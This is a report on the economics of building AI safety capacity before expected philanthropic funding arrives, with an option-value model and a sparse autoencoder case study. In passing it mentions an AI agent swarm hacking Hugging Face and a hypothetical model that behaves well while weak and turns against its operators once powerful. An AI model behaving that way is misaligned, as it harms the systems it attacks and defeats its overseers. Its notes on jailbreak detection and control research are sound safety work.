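# Risks that AI safety capacity built in advance is misdirected or entrenched

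## Building AI safety capacity before the money arrives

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, above all harm from which a society could not easily recover. Outside the AI companies themselves, the field runs largely on donations. Many of its funders expect those donations to grow several times over in the next few years, because founders and employees of AI companies have become very rich and have promised to give away much of their wealth. Some funders are already paying for hiring, training and new organisations so that the field will be ready to use the money when it comes. There is a good argument for doing this, but the people and institutions they fund can turn out to be doing the wrong work and can be hard to redirect.

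### The field and its size

Much AI safety work is technical. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. Others test new models for dangerous abilities. AI control researchers design safeguards to limit the damage if a model works against its operators. People working on policy draft rules, advise governments and study how countries could check on one another's AI projects. A smaller group, the field-builders, trains newcomers and helps them find work.

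These people work at AI companies, universities, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which developed much of the early work on AI control. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

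In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. These estimates come from organisations' websites and a fair amount of guesswork. They leave out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that, so the real field is larger. It is still tiny by the standards of most sciences, and most of its hundred or so organisations had fewer than twenty people on safety work. Training has grown faster than the rest of the field. Fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the 2025 workforce, though many of those programmes are short and not every graduate stays in the field.

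The most useful list of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updates every few weeks. Its rows add up to about $0.57 billion given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Both totals are approximate because grants from one funder to another are counted in both funders' rows, and several of the 2026 entries are targets or Manifund's own estimates.

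More than half of each total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

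However, the 2026 sum counts commitments, which may not all be spent that year. It includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million that Redwood will receive over two years. The field will therefore spend rather less in 2026 than its funders will promise, and the increase from 2025 looks steeper in grants than in staff.

### Capacity and absorptive capacity

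Capacity means the people, organisations, training programmes, tools and grantmakers that turn money into safety work. Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field or organisation can spend in a year before the value of the last dollar falls below an acceptable level.

A hypothetical research group has twelve researchers, three managers and a budget of $3 million a year. Each manager can direct four researchers well. A donor doubles the budget, which would pay for twenty-four researchers, but they would need six managers. The group takes about two years to turn a researcher into a good manager, and only one new manager is ready this year, so its four managers can direct sixteen researchers. The first extra $1 million therefore pays for four more researchers who do useful work. The other $2 million either stays in the bank or pays for eight people whom nobody has time to direct. The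 group's absorptive capacity this year is about $1 million of the $3 million offered.

Now suppose someone had paid two years earlier to train two more managers. The group could then have used the whole $3 million. Early building means paying for capacity like this before the money needed to use it fully has arrived.

"An acceptable level" is a judgement that depends on people's expectations. A funder who thinks extremely powerful AI is two years away will accept weaker projects today than one who thinks it is twenty years away. Some organisations also grow much faster than the invented one. According to Manifund, the chief executive of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in AI safety and now makes small grants, said in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within a year. A training company can probably grow this fast more easily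 than a research group.

Nobody has measured how much money the whole AI safety field can absorb. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to illustrate how funding might outgrow this capacity. In its base case, available funding rises about 31-fold, from the model's 2025 starting point of $0.22 billion to $6.84 billion a year in 2028. The amount the field can use responsibly rises only 4.2-fold, to $0.92 billion. About $20 billion accumulates unspent between 2028 and 2032, and the field does not catch up until 2033.

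The model is an illustration built on assumptions, as its author says. The funders on Manifund's list already expect to give twice that $0.92 billion in 2026, two years ahead of the model's schedule. This mismatch could mean that the model counts a narrower kind of safety work, that the field can absorb money faster than the model allows, or that funders are already past the point where an extra dollar does much good. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

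### The expected money

The largest new sums come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial offering at $83 a share. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about sixty times what Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Because the pledge is in shares, its value changes by about $1.35 billion with every dollar change in the share price.

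A second source of money is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and allowed its board to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. With about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, the first 5% is worth roughly $56 billion at the offer price.

Employees are a third source. They can pledge shares, which the company matches, and about half of them take part. Anthropic expects the founders' pledges, the employee scheme and the new fund together to dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to the announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The founders' pledge is about 10% of the company and the fund is 5%, which leaves roughly 5%, or another $55 billion, for employees' pledges and the matching. This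 estimate is rough, but it suggests that employees as a group could rival the fund in size.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put that stake at about $220 billion in May. The foundation has been slow to turn it into AI safety grants. It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, according to Manifund.

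These are stocks of wealth, but the field depends on the yearly flow. Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, the flow would be about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared it to four or five Gates Foundations in an interview with Smith. He then said of his own organisation's likely share that he had "basically no idea what the future would bring".

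The 10% is the least certain part of the calculation. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year for all causes combined. The same contributor thought that Ransohoff's figure could as easily be far too low.

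Anthropic's staff and non-founder insiders could sell at most 10% of their restricted shares on the first day of trading under the terms of its filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More blocks of shares unlock between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027. A much larger block, of about 1.7 billion shares, unlocks after the company's annual results, according to the prospectus as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so that is the earliest they could realistically give on a large scale.

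Much of this money may never reach AI safety. The nonprofits courting Anthropic's staff include global health and animal welfare groups, and the US Treasury Secretary said at least one co-founder would give to a children's savings programme, AsiaOne reported. Anthropic gave AI's effect on jobs as the example of what its own fund might address, and mentioned large gifts to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It also said it keeps research relevant to AI safety inside the company, which makes such research a less obvious use for the fund. As of late October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would run the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation lists curing diseases and support for civil society alongside AI resilience, and the safety of AI models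 is one of four topics within AI resilience.

Even a small slice would change the field, though. A twentieth of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, which would double the 2026 total.

### The argument for early building

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A large amount of new money for AI safety is likely to arrive within a few years.
2. Organisations take years to grow, and people take years to become good researchers, managers and grantmakers.
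3. If the field is still small when the money comes, donors will spend it slowly or spend it badly.
4. So a dollar that builds capacity now is worth more than a dollar that arrives with the wave.

Jeff Kaufman, who has run a biosecurity project and gives away about half his income, made this argument in December 2025, when Anthropic's listing was still a rumour. He was deciding whether to dip into his savings to donate more that year. He imagined having $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, which would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he gives everything now, the charity has $1.2 million and then $10 million. If he splits the gift evenly, it has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 now therefore raises this year's budget by 9%, while holding it until next year raises that year's budget by 1%.

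How much that matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of value. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1/F, where F is the money the charity already has that year, so a dollar now does ten times as much as a dollar next year. Kaufman put more weight on smooth growth, because a charity that has already grown a little is in a better position to grow a lot. He also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. He listed the ways he could be wrong: Anthropic could fail, its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares, or they might want to fund different things.

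By the autumn of 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was making the same case. It wrote that organisations need time to hire and plan, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". It has acted on this view through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an established organisation. In August 2026 EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, argued in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that large grants go to established organisations, which exist only because someone once gave them a small grant. If that is right, early donors add to the supply of good projects and also decide which organisations the new donors can choose from.

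The second step is well supported. After a year of aggressive hiring, Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Early funding for Redwood seems to have been worthwhile, since Coefficient had helped start the organisation and it was available to call on when the Hugging Face breach happened. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He is not a neutral judge of his own grants, but no government or company had built a substitute.

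The third step is less secure than it sounds, because some parts of the system have sped up considerably. Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its commitments in a year. It took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Grantmaking, at least, can expand quickly, but nobody yet knows how good the extra grants are, and a fast grant can still go to a group with too few managers.

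The argument for giving early also gets weaker as more people act on it. In Kaufman's example, next year's money is ten times this year's. If the field gives $1.85 billion in 2026 and PierreChuzeville's figure of $6.84 billion in 2028, the ratio is below four, and by the same rule of thumb a dollar now is worth a little under four dollars then. If most of the new wealth goes to other causes, the ratio could fall close to one, leaving smoothness as the only advantage. There is still a case for building early, but a donor in December 2026 has a weaker reason to hurry than Kaufman had a year before, unless she is funding something that the larger funders have missed.

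### The case against

The objections come down to five claims:

- Early capacity may go into work that does little for safety, because funders have to choose its direction when they know least.
- Once a field has trained its people in one set of questions and methods, changing course may cost so much that it keeps a worse course even after learning that it is worse.
- Organisations may start to work for their own survival in place of the purpose they began with.
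- The skills that people learn now may be out of date before there is money to employ them.
- The money may never come, which leaves more people than the field can pay, or it may go mostly to organisations that are already established, whatever the merit of their work.

These five cases differ from the ordinary waste that every funder tolerates, because the loss continues after the spending ends or spreads to money the first funder never gave. A foundation that pays $100,000 for a conference where nobody learns anything loses only that $100,000, and it can decline to pay the next year. But a research group on the wrong track keeps recruiting students and reviewing other people's proposals, and a group that has lost its purpose keeps raising funds. Someone who left an engineering career to spend two years on a skill that AI systems then took over can't recover those years. If the expected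 money doesn't arrive, the people organisations hired in anticipation of it compete for the old budgets, and groups that never expanded lose grants as a result. And if new donors choose mainly among the organisations that already exist, a poor choice over a $2 million grant in 2026 can affect where $50 million goes in 2028.

Early builders want this persistence. A manager who trains in 2026 is worth the expense because she will still be managing people in 2029. A critic therefore has to show not only that early capacity lasts, but also that it is worse than what the field would have built later, when it knew more, and that correcting it would be a greater burden than waiting would have been.

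## When building early is worse than waiting

Economists have studied a version of this choice since the 1970s, mostly for land, factories and mines. They ask when an investor should delay an investment that already looks worthwhile. The answer depends on what she would learn by waiting, what she could recover if the investment went wrong, and what she would lose by starting late.

### Option value

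Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) works out the idea for a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. She can't restore the land once she develops it, and she doesn't yet know what development will be worth in the long run.

Suppose developing a piece of land earns its owner 10 in the first period. In the second period, it either earns her another 40 or, if the environmental damage is bad, costs her 30, with equal odds. The second period averages +5, so an owner who considers only averages develops now and expects 15. If she waits, she gives up the first 10 but learns about the damage before she decides. She then develops only in the good case and expects half of 40, or 20. She should therefore wait, even though developing now looks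 profitable.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote the value of learning as

E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N])

where D is the second-period benefit with development, N is the benefit without it, and E is the average over possible futures. The first term is what the owner expects if she chooses after finding out, and the second is what she expects if she has to choose beforehand. Here the difference is 20 − 5 = 15. It is never negative, because an owner who learns something useless can ignore it, and it is zero when no possible news would change her mind.

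Irreversibility reduces the benefit of acting now, but sometimes by too little to justify waiting. If developing earned 20 in the first period, the owner would expect 25 from developing now and still only 20 from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), replying to a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher never argued that people should always postpone irreversible actions.

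Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to firms deciding when to buy equipment, hire workers or develop products. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. With interest at 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building it now gives an expected profit of $300. Business students learn to go ahead whenever that number is positive. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86, which the firm gives up if it builds now.

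If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build it at once, because the $100 of sales it would miss this year by waiting outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

Economists have measured option value in two ways. Fisher thought the two measures were equivalent but later conceded that they are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from being able to wait. For the landowner who earns 10 in the first period, the first measure is 15 and the second is only 5, because she would have made 15 by developing immediately. A donor deciding whether to build now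 needs the net figure, since she also gives something up by waiting.

Waiting has value only if the future is uncertain, the investor can't get all her money back, and she can delay. AI safety capacity meets all three conditions to some degree. Pindyck counted new workers as a partly irreversible investment because hiring, training and firing are expensive.

*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) distinguishes reversibility, which is how much an investor can recover if she changes her mind, from expandability, which is how easily she can invest later if she holds off now. More reversibility makes investing now more attractive, while more expandability makes waiting more attractive. For AI safety, the corresponding questions are how well a research group could change direction and how much a funder could still build if she started in 2028.

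### A small model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. An early builder pays for capacity now, before she knows whether the expected donations will come or which kind of work will turn out to matter. A late builder waits until she knows both. The model has six quantities:

- V is the value of well-aimed capacity once there is money to use it. Here V = 100.
- c is the cost of building it. Here c = 10.
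- p is the chance that the money comes. Here p = 0.8.
- q is the chance that the first direction is right. Here q = 0.5.
- s is the switching loss, the share of the capacity's value that disappears if the first direction is wrong and the group has to change course.
- L is the fraction of V that a late builder can still reach. Here L = 0.6.

The early builder pays c whatever happens. If the money comes, her capacity is worth V when the direction was right and (1 − s)V when it was wrong. Her expected gain is

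pV[1 − (1 − q)s] − c

The late builder pays c only if the money comes. She picks the right direction, but she is late, so her capacity is worth LV. Her expected gain is

p(LV − c)

Subtracting the second from the first, early building wins when

pV[(1 − L) − (1 − q)s] > (1 − p)c

With these numbers, the loss from being late is 80 × 0.4 = 32. Waiting avoids an expected waste of (1 − p)c = 2 from building for money that never arrives, and an expected switching loss of 80 × 0.5 × s = 40s.

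Building early and waiting are equally good at s = 0.75. If s = 0.3, the switching loss is 12, so waiting gains 14 in total and loses 32, which makes building early better by 18. This might describe an organisation whose managers, engineers and computing tools would be useful for almost any kind of safety research. If s = 0.9, the switching loss is 36, so waiting gains 38 and is better by 6. This might describe a group of specialists in one method, with few skills or tools that anyone else wants.

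Changing the other numbers one at a time gives a better idea of which disagreements matter:

| Quantity changed | Early building wins if s = 0.3 | Early building wins if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the money comes (p) | when p is above 0.29 | never |
| Chance the first direction is right (q) | always | when q is above 0.58 |
| Fraction a late builder can reach (L) | when L is below 0.825 | when L is below 0.525 |

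Uncertainty about the money matters less here than one might expect. At s = 0.3, early building is worthwhile even if the money probably won't come, and at s = 0.9 it is a mistake even if the money is guaranteed. This is partly because c is only a tenth of V, and partly because an early builder whose money never comes loses only c in the model. The model leaves out the losses of people who gave up other careers to join her.

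The result for q is more surprising. At s = 0.3, building early is still better than waiting by 6 even if the first direction is certain to be wrong, because most of what the funder builds remains useful after the direction changes. A critic of early building therefore has to show both that funders are bad at choosing research directions and that the people and organisations they fund would be hard to redirect.

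So far the model assumes that capacity keeps its full value until the money comes. In reality staff leave, and some of their skills go out of date. Let d be the share of early capacity's value that survives. The early builder's expected gain becomes

pVd[1 − (1 − q)s] − c

With s = 0.3 and d = 0.7, the early builder expects 37.6. The late builder still expects 40, so waiting is now better by 2.4. The two options break even when d is about 0.74. If the money is two years away, early capacity can lose about 14% of its value a year before waiting becomes better. Many organisations could lose that much through ordinary staff turnover if they didn't replace the people who left.

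### How much a late builder can still reach

L probably varies a lot between kinds of capacity. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and field-building, argued in effect that L is low, because organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies, and some political opportunities close before late money can arrive. The example of trust is more convincing, since a funder in 2028 can hire an excellent policy analyst but can't buy that analyst a two-year record of giving a government good advice.

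L is probably higher for junior researchers. According to one reply posted under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, people in many cases start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved, including some undergraduates. The reply argues that training is therefore worthwhile even if powerful AI is close. But short training times also support waiting, because a funder who starts training people when the money arrives might be only about a year behind.

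The essay also includes an example that favours building early. Marius Hobbhahn received a small grant for safety research in 2022 and joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, in early 2023. He developed his research plan and met some of his first colleagues there, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He said Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS. A funder who began in 2026 could train another researcher quickly, but would have to wait years for an organisation with Apollo's experience. The examples were hand-picked, as the essay acknowledges, so they show that early training can produce something hard to replace later, but not how often it does.

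A shortage of grantmakers is another possible bottleneck. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, quoted in *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The money can still be granted later, so the loss depends on how much less useful safety work is if delayed by a year.

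That could be most of its value to a funder who expects extremely powerful AI very soon, so she should use a lower L. In the example with s = 0.9, lowering L from 0.6 to 0.5 is enough to make building early the better choice. Two funders who agree about a research group's prospects can therefore still disagree about whether to fund it now.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the model, the late builder has a large advantage because she knows which direction is right. It is not obvious how she would learn this.

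Fisher and Hanemann distinguished between independent learning, where information arrives whether or not the investor goes ahead, and dependent learning, where the investor has to go ahead to get it. Learning is dependent when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed off California, as it may. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental decisions.

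If only doing the work reveals the right direction, the late builder is as likely to be wrong as the early builder was, and she suffers the same switching loss. Her expected gain falls to

p(LV[1 − (1 − q)s] − c)

With s = 0.9 and d = 1, the late builder expects 18.4 and the early builder expects 34. The late builder makes the same mistakes, only later, so early building is ahead by 15.6. It was behind by 6 when the late builder learned the right direction by waiting. Even if a wrong first choice destroyed all of the capacity's value, early building would still be ahead by 14.

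*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives two examples that show how much the source of the uncertainty matters. In the first, a project will pay $2.8 when complete. The first stage costs $1, after which there is a 50% chance that the project is finished and a 50% chance that it needs another $4. A firm that always finished the project would lose money on average, because the expected cost is $3. If the firm instead quits when a second stage is needed, its expected profit is $0.4 (half of $2.8, minus $1), so it should start. In the second example, a project that pays $3.2 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal odds. Starting now gives a profit of $0.2. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gives an expected profit of $0.6. The firm should wait, because it will learn the cost without building anything.

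Some of the uncertainty AI safety funders face will resolve whether or not they build anything in the meantime. They will find out how much Anthropic's staff give and to which causes, and they will see what the next generation of AI systems looks like, because companies are going to build those systems anyway. But somebody has to try a method for detecting deception on those systems to find out whether it works.

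A funder who waits can still read the results of experiments that other people fund, so what she learns doesn't depend on her own spending. This is a good reason for one donor to wait, but not for all of them, because there would be no results to read if nobody funded the experiments.

The most realistic case is probably a middle one, in which waiting brings "better (but never complete) information", as the description of Dixit and Pindyck's book puts it. Suppose waiting raises the late builder's chance of choosing the right direction above 50%, but she suffers the same switching loss if she is wrong. With s = 0.9, her chance has to reach about 86% before waiting is better. At 75%, building early is still better by almost 5. An increase from 50% to 86% is a lot to expect from two years of watching other people work, unless one of the main directions fails very visibly.

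### Being locked out

Waiting can also make it harder to learn. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, understand it and apply it, which is different from a field's ability to spend money. They argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what it already knows. They cited an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming.

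Cohen and Levinthal gave two reasons why a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can be locked out of it. First, the firm may not understand the early signs that a technology is becoming important, so it never revises its low opinion of the technology. Second, even if it does notice, it has less knowledge to build on than its competitors, so catching up costs more. Hiring experts is only a partial solution, because new technical staff take a long time to fit in, and much of what they need to know about how the firm works they can learn only by working there.

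If this is true of safety funders, a funder who waits will have a lower L and will also be worse at recognising the right direction when it appears. That strengthens the case for doing something early, but not necessarily for building a lot of one thing.

Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm which keeps practising one activity gets better at it but may become less able to learn anything else. When calculators went from electromechanical to electronic, a number of firms had to leave the business despite plenty of experience, much of it with the wrong technology. A funder who puts all her money into one research agenda in 2026 could similarly struggle to recognise a better one in 2029. A few small grants in different directions would protect her better. *We need unhobbled donors* also recommends funding a range of approaches when nobody knows which will succeed.

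The lockout argument is also about individual firms, and a donor who waits does not leave the whole field empty. A donor who arrives in 2028 can hire or consult people who spent the previous two years doing the work with other funders' money. Lockout is a more serious danger for a line of research that every funder is ignoring, because there will be nobody to hire or consult.

### What the model leaves out

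In the model, misdirected capacity is worth nothing at worst, but some work does harm. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* mentions projects that misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. It also says the good effects of past work have probably been much larger. A simple way to include harm in the model is to let s exceed 1. At s = 1.2, early building loses to waiting by 18, three times as much as at s = 0.9.

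The model also leaves out competition. Pindyck noted that a firm must sometimes invest quickly to stop a competitor from taking the market. Similarly, the first groups to offer a government a way of thinking about AI may influence every later discussion. This is often an argument for moving fast, and a good one for a funder who is confident in her ideas. But if she has only a 50% chance of being right, she is as likely to crowd out a better idea as a worse one.

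The model's most important omission is that funders can build a little at a time. It allows only building everything now or nothing until later, but in Pindyck's first example the firm did best by paying for one stage and then deciding whether to continue. Fisher and Hanemann made the related point that even when an investor has to act in order to learn (dependent learning), how much she should do depends on how much she must do before she learns anything useful.

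Suppose a pilot project costing 1 would reveal the right direction by the time the money comes. The funder could pay for the pilot and then build late. With s = 0.9, she would expect 39, compared with 34 from building everything now and 18.4 from waiting without a pilot. With s = 0.3, building everything now is worth 58, and stopping at a pilot would give up much of that value. Pilots are therefore most useful for work that would be hard to redirect, provided that a small project can answer the question. Ten researchers might find out in a year whether a method works on current AI models, but they would learn much less about whether an organisation of two hundred people could abandon that method if it stopped working.

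## What counts as misdirected safety work

In the last section's model, q is the chance that a funder's first choice of direction is right. q is hard to estimate by counting how many earlier choices were wrong, because people in AI safety disagree about which past work was a mistake, even in the best-known cases. They disagree partly because they use "mistake" to mean several different things.

### A definition

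Capacity is misdirected when it goes to work that does little for safety compared with what the same people and money could have done. A critic of a research group therefore has to name something better that its members could realistically have done, not just show that they achieved little. If a mathematician would have made a poor policy analyst, the field did not lose a good one when he spent years on mathematics.

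The judgement also needs a date. Let W be the value of the work people did and A the value of their best realistic alternative. They knew neither in advance, so the fair test is what they should have expected. Work is misdirected at a given time if

E[W] is much smaller than E[A]

on the evidence that people have then or could get cheaply. Research can begin as a good bet and become misdirected two years later, if the evidence turns against it and people carry on regardless.

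The q in the model is cruder. It measures how directions turn out, whether or not anybody could have known, so a field that made only sensible bets could still have a q of 0.2. A funder needs q to decide whether to build early, and the comparison of expectations to decide whether a grantee has good judgement.

People often call a project misdirected when it was a reasonable bet that failed. Suppose a funder is considering a project that has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, while her best alternative is certain to be worth 6. The project's expected value is 10, so she should choose it. If she makes ten such grants, about nine will fail, and a critic who looks only at results will call those nine misdirected.

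A negative result can also be worth having. If six researchers spend a year finding that a method doesn't work, and sixty others then drop it, the year was productive. This requires the six to publish and explain roughly why the method failed, and the others to act on the result.

Finally, some useful work would have happened without the donor, so the grant that funded it may have achieved almost nothing, even if the research is excellent.

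### Work that companies would pay for anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work. A model that insults customers or deletes their files damages the company's brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. In theory, a company will spend money on preventing such failures until another dollar would earn at least as much if spent on making its models more capable.

If a donor pays for some of the safety work that a company would otherwise fund, the company has less reason to do it and moves its own money elsewhere, most likely into more capable models. The total amount of safety work hardly changes, and the donor has in effect subsidized the company. This applies to grants to nonprofits as much as to work inside companies, provided the companies can use the results. The argument is stronger than it was a year ago because the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 gave companies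 more reason to pay for safety themselves.

Donors who fund work that a company would have done anyway often still buy time. If a donor spends $2 million on a tool for blocking malicious instructions to AI agents, and a company would have built the same tool nine months later, she has bought nine months of protection. That could be a good use of the money if those months are dangerous, but it is a poor use if the company would have had the tool before anyone needed it.

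The argument assumes that companies know how much safety work is in their interest, but a company that has just suffered a breach has usually learned that it was doing too little. It also applies poorly to research that every company can use, since each gains by leaving the expense to a competitor. Commercial incentives mostly cover failures that customers or courts would notice. If a model behaved well while it was weak and acted against its operators once it was powerful, its developer would lose no customers until it was too late to prevent the harm.

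Donors should probably look for safety research that companies leave out. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the public research of leading companies by topic and concluded that some approaches might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or academics. The companies did publish on improving human feedback, which they need for their products. A map like this goes out of date quickly, though, and it omits unpublished work.

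### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers can read the numbers but can't easily interpret them, because a single number may be high for several unrelated subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each list x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, each f is the strength of that direction in the current text, and b is a constant. There may be millions of directions, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept a person would recognise. If one stood for deception, a developer could watch for it directly.

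The method became popular in late 2023, after Anthropic and other groups found many readable features in small language models. Anthropic applied it to one of its commercial models in May 2024, and Google DeepMind trained a large set of autoencoders on its Gemma models and released them publicly. By late 2025, the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on it, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* page.

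*EIS XIII* (2024) raised early doubts in response to Anthropic's May 2024 work, which it said consisted of illustrative examples and hand-picked demonstrations. These were useful for science but did not yet show that the method could compete with others at finding and fixing faults in models.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of that kind, on methods for detecting when a user asks a Gemma model for something harmful. This included requests disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction in the model's activity from labelled examples.

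The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original numbers, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed.

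Smith and colleagues at DeepMind decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They said that their own experiments would not have been enough to change their minds, but other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reported that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets, the one task where the DeepMind team had found them helpful. The two projects were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind team speculated that the field was "over-invested" in autoencoders, but still thought them useful for exploring strange behaviour in models.

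The team took about nine months to set out its new direction in full. Nanda, who leads it, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he thought that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a useful addition to other safety methods. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on other researchers to choose concrete safety problems and measure their progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Six of the eight people who wrote the March post also co-wrote the December one, so the team changed direction with most of its people still in place.

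The rest of the field has moved more slowly, and may not be moving in the same direction. The *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) page of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in that area, fewer than the estimate for sparse autoencoders. Both estimates are rough, and the same person can be counted in both.

Some good evidence supports the older method, sparse autoencoders. In the same month as DeepMind's decision, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025) reported that they were among the most effective tools in an exercise where researchers had to find a hidden goal in a model. Other papers from 2025 found them good for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and, if researchers select the right features, for steering its behaviour.

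More recent evidence is less favorable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The share recovered from real language models may be higher or lower, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

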